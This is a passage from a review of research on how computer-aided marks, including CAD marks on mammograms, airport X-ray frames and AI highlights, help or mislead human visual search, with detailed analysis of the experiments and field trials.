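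Neither this team nor Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe calculated a break-even validity, the proportion of correct cues above which cues help on balance, but it can be calculated from their hit rates. In the 2012 experiment, correct marks raised the hit rate by 16 points and misplaced marks lowered it by 25, so the break-even validity is about 0.61. For the reliable cues of 2024, the gain was 26 points and the loss 21, so it is about 0.45. Both systems marked 75% of targets, so both helped people find more targets overall. The calculation leaves out false alarms, and the 2012 figure treats every unmarked target as if it came with a misplaced mark.

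The 0.45 figure also applies only to people who trust the circles as much as that group did. If the reliable circles had suddenly become right only 25% of the time and people had kept using them in the same way, they would have found about 54% of the targets, compared with 63% for people without cues. The group whose circles were unreliable from the start found 67%.

Trusting the circles saved time but did little to help people find targets. The trusting group found 5 percentage points more of the circled targets than the wary group, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 20 points fewer of the uncircled ones. At 75% validity, a group that found circled and uncircled targets at the wary group's rates would have found about 78% of all targets, almost the same as the trusting group. The trusting group was about a second faster on most images.

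### Evidence that people quit early

Images without a target show most clearly when people give up, because people can't end the search by finding one. When a circle was on an L in these images, people with reliable cues answered "absent" after 3.3 seconds. People without cues took 4.4 seconds on the same images, and people with unreliable cues took about as long.

The group with reliable cues gave up about 0.85 seconds sooner than the no-cue group even on images that had no circle. A circle shortened the search by a further quarter of a second, a statistically significant difference, so most of the time saved did not depend on a circle being present. People seem to have searched more briefly overall once they had learned that the circles were usually right, and slightly more briefly still when they had checked a circle. A study that compares marked and unmarked images within one group of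 users would detect only the smaller effect.

The design complicates this because, in both groups with cues, images without a circle never contained a target, so anyone who noticed could have answered "absent" at once. Moher and colleagues think few people noticed. People with unreliable cues did not speed up on these images. When asked how often such images contained a target, people with reliable cues said 18% on average and people with unreliable cues said 27%, when the correct answer was zero. But the group with reliable cues, which gave the lower estimate, did speed up, so partly learning the pattern may explain some of its general speed-up.

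The experiment also had no eye tracking. Shorter searches and more misses fit early quitting well, but some people may have looked at the T and dismissed it because it had no circle. The 2012 experiment found that people looked at less of the display, but it did not find that they finished sooner. Early quitting is the best single explanation of the two sets of results together, though unequal weighting of the evidence may also have contributed.

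Other experiments have also found that people detect fewer targets when a circle marks the wrong place. *Early quitting in visual search*, a later conference abstract, reports that people found 50% of targets when a red circle was elsewhere, 66% without cues and 92% when the circle was right. In *How does user control over cue presentation and removal influence the early quitting effect*, Mbithi, Payne and Moher report 48% with the circle elsewhere and 70% at baseline. Moher was involved in these experiments, so the three results are less independent than if they had come from separate laboratories.

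An eye-catching object can make people quit a search early even when it gives no information about the target. In *Distracting Objects Induce Early Quitting in Visual Search* (2020), Moher added a conspicuous distractor that was never the target. People gave up sooner on images without a target and missed more targets, including when targets were rare. The effect is usually small. In one set of results from *Feedback, Distraction and Quitting Thresholds*, a distractor shortened target-absent searches by 60 milliseconds and lowered detection from 91% to 88%. A trusted circle in the wrong place did several times as much harm, though on a harder task. It remains unclear why unreliable circles, which were just as conspicuous as reliable ones, caused no early quitting. Moher and colleagues suggest that people look at a useless distractor involuntarily but sensibly choose to start with a circle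 that is sometimes right.

People can partly control when they quit searching. When Durgin, McDaniel and Moher (2026) made it more effortful to answer "absent" in *Effortful responses change quitting strategies in visual search*, people searched longer and missed fewer targets. But caring more about accuracy may not fully protect them. In *Emphasizing responder speed or accuracy*, instructions and feedback that stressed accuracy reduced the extra misses caused by a distractor, but people still quit early.

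### Masses in mammogram images

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, used more realistic images than letters in noise. They pasted masses into real mammograms and showed the images to untrained volunteers, 24 in each experiment. A red box simulated the CAD mark. Among images with a mass, 60% had the box in the right place, 20% had it in the wrong place and 20% had no box. About a quarter of the images without a mass also had a box.

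The researchers also varied how common the targets were. In the high-prevalence condition, half the images contained a mass, compared with 2% or 4% in the low-prevalence condition. Earlier research had found that people miss many more targets when targets are rare. The table shows the percentage of masses missed. The "no aid" column comes from separate volunteers who never saw a box.

| Target | Prevalence | No aid | Right box | Wrong box | No box on this image |
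|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One familiar cancer | High | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| One familiar cancer | Low | 10.2 | 5.6 | 14.8 | 25.8 |
| Any of four cancers | High | 8.5 | 2.1 | 24.8 | 13.5 |
| Any of four cancers | Low | 20.0 | 3.0 | 24.4 | 16.3 |
| Any of four benign masses | High | 2.7 | 2.4 | 22.3 | 4.6 |
| Any of four benign masses | Low | 8.5 | 4.0 | 18.8 | 6.6 |

With one familiar, rare cancer, a missing box did more harm than a misplaced one, because images with a box were much more likely to contain a cancer. Of the 1,250 images with a box, 80 contained a cancer (6.4%), compared with only 20 of the 3,750 images without one (0.5%). People therefore had reason to take an image seriously if it had a box, even a misplaced one, and to move on if it had none. In the same experiment, boxes on images without a cancer made people answer "absent" more slowly, the reverse of what happened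 with the reliable circles. The "no aid" volunteers are therefore a better baseline than unmarked images, which are not a neutral comparison when other images have marks.

Misplaced boxes did the most harm when people had a range of masses to look for. Benign masses were easier to see than cancers, and people rarely missed them without a box, but with a misplaced box people missed them almost as often as the cancers. This suggests that on some images people stopped before looking properly outside the box, in which case a mass's visibility would make no difference. If the main problem were that people demanded stronger evidence outside the box, they should have missed the benign masses less often than the cancers.

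Search times do not consistently support this. Kunar and colleagues repeated the high-prevalence condition with new volunteers, who took over two seconds to reject images without a mass, slightly longer than the volunteers with no aid. The new volunteers still missed 18% of cancers and 15% of benign masses when the box was elsewhere. As in the 2012 experiment, people can change where they spend their search time without a visible change in the total.

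Boxes also caused commission errors, but only when people had a range of masses to look for. In the main experiment, people reported a mass in 46% to 47% of empty images with a box and 27% to 32% of those without one. In the repeat, the rates were 11% with a box and 7% without. Volunteers with no aid made this error on 11% to 13% of images. Moher and colleagues found no reliable rise in false alarms with their circles, perhaps because a T is a much better-defined target than "any suspicious mass".

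After reporting a mass, people had to say whether it was cancerous or benign. In the main experiment, they correctly classified 60% of the cancers they detected when the box was elsewhere, 74% when there was no box and 72% when the box was on the cancer. In the repeat experiment, the figures were 72%, 81% and 82%. These results suggest that a misplaced mark can distort judgement as well as search. Kunar and colleagues propose that people came to regard anything outside the box as harmless.

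If people assumed that masses outside the box were benign, they should have been unusually good at identifying benign ones there, but they got 70% right, compared with 74% when there was no box. A simpler possibility is that some people mistook healthy tissue inside the box for a mass. Participants did not have to point to the mass, so this mistake counted as a hit if there was a real mass elsewhere, and they then had to guess what kind it was. Given how often people reported masses in images that had a box but no mass, this could account for some of the misidentified cancers. The miss rates in the table would then understate how often people overlooked masses outside the box.

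Misplaced marks might be expected to do more harm when targets are rare, because a target elsewhere is then very unlikely if the marked area is empty. In *Worse in real life*, Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) found that simple marks did more harm to the detection of unmarked targets when targets were uncommon in an artificial task modelled on mammography. The results with mammograms are less clear, since people searching for a range of masses missed about as many outside the box at low prevalence as at high prevalence.

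### What novices and artificial displays can show

These experiments can show whether the marks cause people to miss targets. In practice, software tends to fail on difficult images, so people would miss more unmarked targets than marked ones even if they ignored the marks. Moher and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same images to every group. Laboratories can also collect enough cases. Kunar and colleagues mention a team that needed six months to insert 50 mammograms with cancers into a screening service's normal workload. In a single low-prevalence condition of Kunar and colleagues' own study, each volunteer searched 5,000 images containing 100 cancers.

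The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to radiologists. They have years of training, know where disease tends to appear and face serious consequences if they miss it. Moher and colleagues argue that experts nevertheless rely on the same basic search abilities as everyone else, which makes it reasonable to expect the same kind of error but gives little basis for predicting how often it will happen. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* notes that few studies have measured how marks change how radiologists search.

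Several features of the laboratory tasks could make the harm look smaller or larger than it would be at work. The box in the mammogram experiments had an area equal to more than a third of a typical image, so a wrong box left less to search than a red circle, which covered one letter out of twelve. The circled Ls were ordinary distractors, whereas real software tends to mark things that resemble the target, which take longer to rule out. If real marks fail mostly on difficult images, as Moher and colleagues suspect, the people using them will also have to find the hardest targets without help.

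These experiments also didn't test explanations, because a circle or box was the system's entire output. Participants who found nothing inside it had no other advice to consider, whereas a misplaced AI highlight comes with a correct label.

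## Experiments that change how marks are shown

In Moher and colleagues' experiment, people shown unreliable circles kept most of the benefit of a correct mark and suffered almost none of the harm from a misplaced one. It can therefore be possible to reduce the harm without losing most of the benefit. Nobody would make software less accurate to get this result, so researchers have tried changing when the marks appear, what they look like, what instructions come with them and how many places they cover.

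### Marks after a first search

The US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to examine a mammogram without marks before they turn on detection software. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested whether this delay helps. In each condition, students with no medical training searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of these, was in the wrong place in 20, and was absent from the other 20. A quarter of the images without a cancer also had a box.

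The first experiment compared showing boxes with the image to showing them only on request. In the request condition, students answered "present" or "absent", then chose whether to see the software's result and answer again. They asked for it on 34% of trials. They missed more cancers than when boxes appeared with the image (32% against 26%), mainly because they often didn't see the correct boxes. But they made fewer false alarms (17% against 30%), apparently because many misleading boxes also went unseen. When they asked for the result and a box appeared on an image without a cancer, they made more false alarms than when boxes appeared with the image. The number of cancers they missed when the box was misplaced did not change significantly.

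Some students may not have been trying very hard, since Kunar excluded 14% of the data as outliers and many responses took less than a fifth of a second. Drew, Guthrie and Reback had found more encouraging results with marks on request, but their participants earned points for performing well and may have asked for the marks more often.

In the second experiment, 20 students always saw the software's result after their first answer and then answered again. They missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when boxes appeared with the image, and the number of false alarms was about the same. The improvement came mainly from images with a misplaced box. When the box was right, students missed slightly more cancers if it appeared later (11% against 6%). Kunar suggests that some students stuck to their first answer even when the box contradicted it.

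The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks. Correct boxes were three times as common as misplaced ones, so if the 21% and 29% give equal weight to each type of image, the improvement across the actual mix of images was only about 3 percentage points.

It is also unclear why showing the box later helped. The first answer took 1.3 seconds and the second about 0.5 seconds, which is too short for another thorough search. Kunar proposes that students took the box as a sign that they had missed something and switched to "present". They did not have to point to the cancer, so switching on an image with a cancer would count as a hit even if they were looking at healthy tissue. But the same habit should have produced more false alarms on images with a box and no cancer, and it didn't. At least part of the improvement may have come from students doing their first search without a box to distract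 them from the cancer.

Delaying the marks could still make the first search less thorough. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study in which Du-Crow and colleagues found that people examined less of an image when they knew marks would follow than when they had no software, and the expected marks seemed to act as a "safety net". Kunar takes the lower miss rate with later boxes as evidence against this concern, but the experiment had no eye tracking and no group that searched without boxes. Students who saw the boxes later may have searched less thoroughly than they would have without boxes, and still missed less than students who saw them immediately.

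### Graded marks

A box doesn't show how confident the software was. If the threshold is 50%, an area scored at 51% gets the same box as one scored at 99%, and an area scored at 49% gets none. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) tried replacing boxes with shading that grew stronger as the software's confidence rose. They ran seven experiments with online volunteers.

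In the first four experiments, people looked for handwritten 2s among other digits. Digits that a simulated classifier rated as more likely to be 2s appeared darker. One experiment used arrays of 49 and 100 digits to measure the search slope, the extra time each added item takes. Shading from a fairly good classifier (d′ = 2.56) made the slope significantly flatter than no shading. With a weaker classifier (d′ = 1.05), the difference narrowly missed significance. A flatter slope suggests that the shading guided people's attention towards likely targets, because a general saving in time, such as a quicker start, would have been the same for both array sizes.

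Another experiment compared graded shading with two-level shading, in which every digit above 50% was dark and the rest were pale. People found more 2s with graded shading, even though the classifiers were weak (d′ between 0.75 and 1.25). In a third experiment, arrays contained zero, one or two targets and people decided when to stop searching. Shading did not shorten their searches of arrays without a target, so there was no sign of early quitting. Random shading seemed to lower detection slightly.

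Kneusel and Mozer then trained a real neural network to find restaurants of one fast-food chain in satellite photographs. People searched the photographs with no highlights, with red boxes or with a red tint that varied with the network's confidence. The table shows results from two experiments with 90 people each. In the first, a buzzer sounded after every wrong click and people could continue. In the second, they submitted a single answer.

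| | No highlights | Boxes | Graded tint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, buzzer after wrong clicks | 44% | 63% | 71% |
| Restaurants found, single answer | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Time to give up when there was no restaurant (first experiment) | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |

In both experiments, people found more restaurants with the tint than with boxes. In the second experiment, they made more commission errors (reporting a restaurant that wasn't there) with either kind of highlight than with none. Average sensitivity (d′) was 2.07 without highlights, 2.45 with boxes and 2.60 with the tint, but the difference between boxes and tint fell just short of significance.

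In the first of these two experiments, the tint also helped people find restaurants that the network had scored below 50%. These had no box in the box condition, and people found more of them with the tint than with boxes or no highlights. Boxes elsewhere in the image did not measurably harm detection of these restaurants, unlike the misplaced marks in most of the experiments with letters and mammograms. This may be because the photographs had a median of six boxes and never more than one restaurant. People could see that most boxes were wrong, so they were in much the same position as Moher and colleagues' group with unreliable circles.

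Graded marks should help most when the network is unsure. A restaurant with a score of 30% still gets some colour, whereas a threshold would have left it unmarked. But if the network is confidently wrong, the strongest colour is in the wrong place and the target has almost none. Kneusel and Mozer's results do not separate these two situations.

In another, more artificial study, people searched clusters of coloured dots. Rings with graded shading helped them more than rings that were either present or absent, so the advantage of graded marks doesn't depend on tinting the image itself.

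### Arrows, maps and pictures

*Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of cue in an augmented-reality headset, which displays graphics over the wearer's view of a real room. Participants studied a picture of a small toy-brick model for five seconds, then looked for the model among 48 similar ones. The cues were an arrow that pointed to the model, a minimap (a small plan of the room with the model's position marked), and an icon that kept the picture of the model in view.

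For 28 participants, the cues were wrong on 17% of trials. On these trials, the target was missing, the arrow and minimap marked a lookalike in the room, and the correct response was to report the target absent. The experiment therefore measured commission errors, in which people accept the wrong object. It does not show whether a wrong arrow would make people miss a target elsewhere in the room.

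When the cues were right, the arrow helped most. It saved about ten seconds per search, and people were correct 89% of the time, compared with 80% with the icon and 65% with no cue. When the cues were wrong, accuracy fell to 13% with the arrow, to about the same level with the minimap, and to 43% with the icon. (One sentence in the paper implies 57% for the icon, but the rest of the analysis fits 43%.) These figures are rough because each person had only two trials in which each cue was wrong.

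Warden and colleagues conclude that people follow a cue more blindly when it is more compelling. But people took longer to respond when the cue was wrong, so they may sometimes have doubted it. The icon also had an advantage unrelated to trust, because even on the "wrong" trials it showed the true target, which people could compare with the lookalike. People with the arrow had to rely on memory, and some of them may have checked the lookalike and failed to notice the difference.

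At 83% reliability, the arrow's overall accuracy still works out slightly higher, at about 76% compared with 74% for the icon. If people's accuracy with correct and incorrect cues did not change with reliability, the icon would become more accurate below about 77% reliability. People would still be much slower with the icon, since those who had it took longer than those with no cue.

### Warnings and messages

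A warning is much easier to add than a new display. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested warnings in three mammogram experiments with 40 students each. Half the students read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read a warning.

The first, milder warning told students that boxes could cause them to miss a cancer. It had no detectable effect. The second said that the boxes were often wrong and that students should ignore them. When half of the images contained a cancer, students who read this stronger warning missed fewer cancers outside misplaced boxes and made fewer false alarms on images with a box. They found about as many correctly marked cancers as students who did not read it. When a tenth of the images contained a cancer, the stronger warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

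Misplaced boxes still caused more errors, so the students evidently kept using the boxes to some extent. The weighting account explains how a warning could reduce the harm and preserve the benefit. As trust in a box increases, the harm from a wrong cue rises steeply while the benefit of a right one levels off, so trusting a box somewhat less can prevent many misses and lose little of the benefit.

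The evidence for the strong warning is limited. Students who didn't get it were told to use the boxes, so the difference between the groups could come partly from this encouragement. A third group with neutral instructions would have shown whether it did. The statistical evidence that the strong warning reduced misses was also weak. Students who read it did not take longer to answer (1.6 seconds on average, against 1.7), which suggests that they changed how they used the boxes without searching for longer.

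Kunar and Watson suspect that people cannot fully ignore a bright box because it attracts attention automatically. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the box with an indirect cue, a written message beside the mammogram. Across four experiments with 36 to 39 students each, the message was either definite ("Cancer Present") or less certain ("Cancer Likely"). Messages appeared either only when the software flagged cancer or on every image, with a corresponding message when it found nothing. They were right on two thirds of images.

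People still made more errors when the software was wrong, so a conspicuous mark on the image cannot be the only cause of over-reliance. They missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only as an alert. This result gives no evidence that softer wording, meant to warn people that the software may be wrong, prevents misses.

### Marking every item

If every possible target is marked, the marks can't direct people to the wrong one. *Errors in visual search* tested this kind of marking by having people search for a T among Ls in visual noise. Each display had 24 letters and appeared twice. In the first experiment, one of the two showings had a yellow box around every letter.

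The boxes reduced misses only for the faintest targets, and a second experiment had the same result. Eye tracking suggested that the boxes mainly prevented search errors. People who missed a faint T without boxes had usually not looked close to it. With boxes, they looked much closer to it, and most of the remaining misses were recognition errors. In the second experiment, the boxes also slowed the search for clearer targets, which people rarely missed anyway.

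Earlier experiments by the same researchers tested two other aids to a complete search, a dot that highlighted random positions and a window that moved across the display in a spiral. Neither reduced misses. Marking every item also has a practical limit, because software must first find all the items. If it leaves one out, the missing box could lead searchers to skip that place.

### What the results suggest for AI highlights

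None of these experiments tested an explanation of a classifier's decision, so applying their results to AI explanations is an inference. Kneusel and Mozer came closest, since their highlights used a real network's confidence scores.

Kunar's results suggest asking overseers for a first answer before showing them a highlight. The highlight should then appear automatically, because people may rarely request it. Patterson and Kunar's results suggest also hiding the classifier's label until overseers have given that first answer, since people can rely too much on advice that doesn't mark a location. Overseers should also have to point to the fault, so that agreeing with a misplaced box does not count as finding it. The drawback is that overseers must search every image fully without help, which loses the time that highlights are often meant to save.

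The satellite experiments support showing how likely each area is to contain a fault. A saliency map looks similar to Kneusel and Mozer's tint, but its colours show how much each area influenced the model's label. An area can influence the label strongly without being likely to contain a fault, so the satellite experiments are not evidence that saliency maps help.

In the headset experiment, people noticed more often that the target was missing when a picture of it stayed in view than when an arrow marked a lookalike, but the arrow worked better when the target was present. An inspection system could similarly show a picture of a fault-free product beside the highlighted one. This might help overseers reject false alarms, but it would do little to help them find a fault outside the highlighted area unless they also compared the rest of the product with the picture.

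A warning about misplaced highlights probably needs to be blunt and include instructions on what to do differently. Even then, Kunar and Watson's results give little reason to expect people to miss fewer faults where faults are rare, as they are in most screening work. Marking every item may be more useful there if the product has a known set of parts. For example, software could outline every solder joint on a circuit board and leave the inspector to judge each one. This would probably help inspectors find faint faults that they would otherwise never look at, but it would slow the inspection.

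## Mammography and other professional search with marks

Experiments suggest that radiologists and airport screeners miss more targets when marks are wrong, even though they know what their targets look like, search thousands of images a year and have strong reasons not to miss anything. The harm from wrong marks may therefore not be limited to novices. However, the best-known study is weaker evidence about misplaced marks than it first appears.

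### Mammogram readers and the cancers that software missed

In a British trial, 50 professional mammogram readers judged 180 cases with and without an early computer-aided detection (CAD) program, and the marks did not significantly change their average performance. The program left only about a quarter of the 60 cancers unmarked, too few to show how wrong output affects readers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore assembled a harder set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. Of those 30, the program had marked the cancer in 10, marked only other places in 11 and marked nothing in 9.

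Twenty readers from the trial judged the new cases with the marks, and 19 other professionals judged them without. The table shows how often they recalled women with cancer for further tests.

| Software's output | Recalled without marks | Recalled with marks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer marked | 90% | 81% | −9 points |
| Only other places marked | 66% | 53% | −13 points |
| Nothing marked | 46% | 21% | −25 points |

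The last two differences are statistically significant and agree with the laboratory findings, but the readers were not assigned to the groups at random. Alberdi and colleagues decided to test people without marks only after seeing how badly the first group had done. The readers with marks also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, which the marks are unlikely to have caused. On the bell-curve scale of signal detection theory, the gap between the groups is similar for correctly marked cancers (0.40) and cancers with marks elsewhere (0.34), and larger for cancers with no marks (0.71). So the result for misplaced marks may reflect only a general difference between the two groups.

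Much of that general difference arose because readers with marks were more cautious about recalling cases. They recalled 52% of all cancers and 10% of normal cases, while readers without marks recalled 68% and 14%. These averages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3 with marks and 1.5 without, and a criterion (c) of about 0.6 and 0.3, where a higher c means more reluctance to recall. For two of the cancers, none of the 20 readers with marks recalled the case, but 6 and 4 of the 19 readers without marks did. At least two experienced readers could not see these cancers even with a magnifying glass after learning where they were, so the readers who recalled them were probably more willing to recall cases in general.

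A blank image did more harm than a misplaced mark, probably because it was the more informative signal. This program put about two marks on the average case, so readers must have been used to marks on healthy tissue. In each set of cases in the original trial, 1 or 2 cancers and 6 to 11 normal cases had no marks, so a blank case contained a cancer between 8% and 25% of the time. In the new set, the figure was a third, but readers had learned how far to trust a blank image when it was less likely to contain a cancer.

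They seem not to have noticed. Only ten returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful, because there were fewer distracting ones.

Patient Care, a trade publication, reported a similar pattern in another reader study. Among cancers diagnosed within a year, doctors found 82.7% of those the software marked when reading without CAD and 83.1% when reading with it. Among unmarked cancers, they found 37.4% without CAD but only 30.1% with it. The software would have to mark about 95% of cancers for the gain to offset the loss. That estimate is rough, because it depends on a benefit of less than half a percentage point and because "unmarked" again covers both blank images and misplaced marks. But when correct marks help this little, even a small harm from missing or misplaced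 marks can outweigh the benefit.

### Stronger and weaker readers

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the original trial, in which 50 people read every case with and without CAD, in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. Using only the readings without CAD, they measured each reader's skill as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of normal cases recalled, and each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it.

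For the 44 less skilled readers, CAD raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most skilled, it lowered detection of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). That is roughly 32 more correct recall decisions in the first group and 13 fewer in the second, so the lack of an average effect isn't surprising.

This does not establish that highlights harm experts. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and they chose the dividing lines after looking at the pattern in the data. The loss also rests on only about 90 decisions. The six readers ranked as the best on the same unaided readings that serve as the baseline, and people who come top partly through luck tend to do worse the next time, with or without marks. The six recalled 40% of the harder cancers unaided, so a drop of 14.5 points takes them to about 26%,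 close to the 29% that the other readers recalled unaided. We would expect roughly this result if their lead on these cancers had been luck.

Povyakalo and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely because the skill scores did not correlate significantly with the share of cancers recalled. But the correlation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08), and the share of cancers recalled makes up half of the skill score. They also found no significant effect when they analysed cancers with correct and incorrect marks separately, so even if the loss is real, incorrect marks may not have caused it.

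Thomas Dratsch, who led a study of wrong AI predictions in mammography, had instead expected less experienced radiologists to be the most affected, according to Inside Precision Medicine. It is still unclear whether expertise protects people from wrong marks.

A less contentious result of the reanalysis is that the software failed on the same cancers as the readers. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers (82%) but only 4 of the 15 harder ones (27%). Without CAD, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 90% of the easier cancers and 29% of the harder ones. So a reader who learns that the marks are usually right learns this mostly from cancers that need no mark. Laboratory experiments that misplace marks at random leave out this overlap between the software's failures and the readers'. The overlap probably makes real software less helpful and harder to judge than simulated software.

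### Airport screeners

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested misplaced marks more directly. They analysed data from 99 certified screeners at one international airport, who each searched 534 realistic X-ray images of cabin bags for bombs, guns and knives. Simulated software put a red frame around anything that might be explosive. When it framed a harmless object in a bag that had a knife elsewhere, the mark was misplaced, even though the software was not designed to detect knives.

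Each screener saw 48 correct frames on bombs and 32 wrong ones. The groups differed only in where the wrong frames appeared. One group saw them all on harmless bags, another saw them all on bags that held a gun or knife outside the frame, and a mixed group saw half on each kind of bag.

Screeners whose wrong frames were all on harmless bags found about 8 percentage points more knives than the other two groups. Misplaced frames did not clearly reduce detection of guns, which are easier to see, although the mixed group found fewer guns than the group with ordinary false alarms. The difference between knives and guns fits the prediction that wrong marks do the most harm when the target is hard to see.

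The drop on a bag with a misplaced frame may be larger than eight points. The eight-point average covers all 32 knives, but only 16 of them came with a misplaced frame in the second group and only 8 in the mixed group. If the frames affected only the bags they appeared on, the drop on those bags was about 16 points in the second group and 32 in the mixed group. For novices searching for a T among Ls, the drops were 21 and 25 points. But the frames may also have changed how screeners searched other bags, in which case the 16- and 32-point estimates overstate the harm per frame.

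The difference between the two groups makes sense because, in the second group, a frame with no bomb inside always meant that there was a gun or knife elsewhere, while in the mixed group it meant that only half the time. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the second group learned to keep searching when a frame proved wrong.

Unlike the students who searched mammograms, the screeners had to click on the target itself to score a hit. They were not fully protected by reading a warning that a frame might be wrong while a gun or knife was elsewhere, or by practising on 66 images with feedback. It is less clear how the frames harmed their performance, because response times were about the same in all groups and nobody tracked the screeners' eyes. The screeners may have spent the same time searching but divided it differently, as in some of the laboratory searches.

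Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with a frame for a second search, while screeners continue to check the image for all kinds of weapon. Screeners would then no longer decide whether a framed bag needs a second search, which is the decision a misplaced frame distorts, but more bags would have to be opened.

### Students and soldiers

Huegli and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, in which students searched greyscale luggage images for knives. Correct marks helped the students, especially when the marks were reliable, but they missed most of the knives when the mark was in the wrong place. Misplaced marks hurt the students far more than the screeners, but training may not be the reason, because the images and the marking system also differed.

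*Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task* (Goh, 2005) compared a direct cue, a green circle around a possible target, with an indirect one, a green border around the whole image. Making the circle more reliable improved performance, but making the border more reliable helped very little. Once the aids were removed, people who had used either one did better than people who had never had one, and the advantage was greatest for those who had used the more reliable circle. Eye tracking showed that the circle led people to spend longer inspecting the target, which may have taught them to recognise it. Most studies of wrong marks would not detect this benefit, because they measure performance only while the marks are on.

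Military researchers have studied cues in searches of terrain. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and looked for camouflaged targets, with cues that were right either 100% or 75% of the time. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) found that cues helped people detect the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones. People noticed more of the unexpected targets when the cues were partly reliable. This resembles the red-circle result, in which wrong marks harmed only people who had learned to trust them.

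### CAD in American clinics

US regulators approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) program for mammography in 1998, and clinics adopted the technology widely. But the software "never seemed to live up to expectations", according to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*.

Two large comparisons did much to establish that view. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) compared 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. At those seven, the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, while the rise in cancers detected was not statistically significant. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) found that radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it.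 Among radiologists who worked both ways, detection was significantly lower with CAD.

Neither study randomised patients, and clinics that buy software may differ from those that don't. But the lack of benefit is puzzling given the laboratory results, in which even circles that marked the target only 25% of the time helped people when they were right. One possible explanation is that marks in mammography are right far less often. With two marks per case and about five cancers per thousand women, a radiologist would see about 2,000 marks for every four or five cancers correctly marked. No laboratory experiment has used marks that were so rarely right. A radiologist who has dismissed several hundred marks in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one, even if it is right.

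### The Swedish screening trial

Newer systems have produced much better results. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and that both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with AI, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

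It is tempting to count this as a success for marks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, discusses the trial under tasks in which a system flags findings. But the AI did several other things as well, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe in detail:

- It gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about a tenth of the total.
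- Radiologists saw the score while they read. In the terms of cueing research, this is an indirect cue.
- The software flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
- It marked suspicious places, but only in examinations that scored 8 or more, about 30% of the total. The marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had finished a first reading.

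Sorting alone could have raised detection. In earlier studies with the same software, 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers were in examinations that scored 10. If that held in the trial, 5% to 6% of the examinations on the double-reading list led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.6% of all examinations. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, and these radiologists knew which list they were reading from. The instruction to recall the riskiest 1% would also have caught some cancers even if no one looked at a mark.

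AI can also improve screening when radiologists don't see its output during their reading. In another prospective study, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI acted as a third reader and sent high-scoring examinations to a consensus discussion. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than conventional reading.

The marks in the Swedish trial may still have helped. They came with regional risk scores and appeared after radiologists had searched unaided. In Kunar's experiment with students, that order reduced misses from misplaced boxes. To measure the marks' effect, researchers would need a third group of women whose radiologists had the sorting, the scores and the recall rule but no marks.

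### Why so large a trial says little about one wrong mark

Field trials, unlike laboratory studies, can show what a health service needs to know: whether a whole system finds more cancers at real prevalence, with experienced staff and real consequences. The Swedish result is favourable, though Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quotes a radiologist who points out that it comes from one country, one AI system, one type of machine and fairly experienced readers.

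Misplaced marks can still do substantial harm when marks help overall, as Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe's experiment with letters showed. The net gain in Sweden was about the same size as the gain in that experiment, and misplaced marks could have caused a similar loss there.

To look for that loss, researchers would have to examine the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 of these with AI and 93 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many interval cancers are new or were invisible at screening. Lång and colleagues cite research in which 20% to 30% had shown highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram, which would mean only 16 to 25 in the AI group. Researchers could check how many of those had a misplaced mark, but with so few cases,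 even a loss as large as the ones in the laboratory would be hard to tell from chance.

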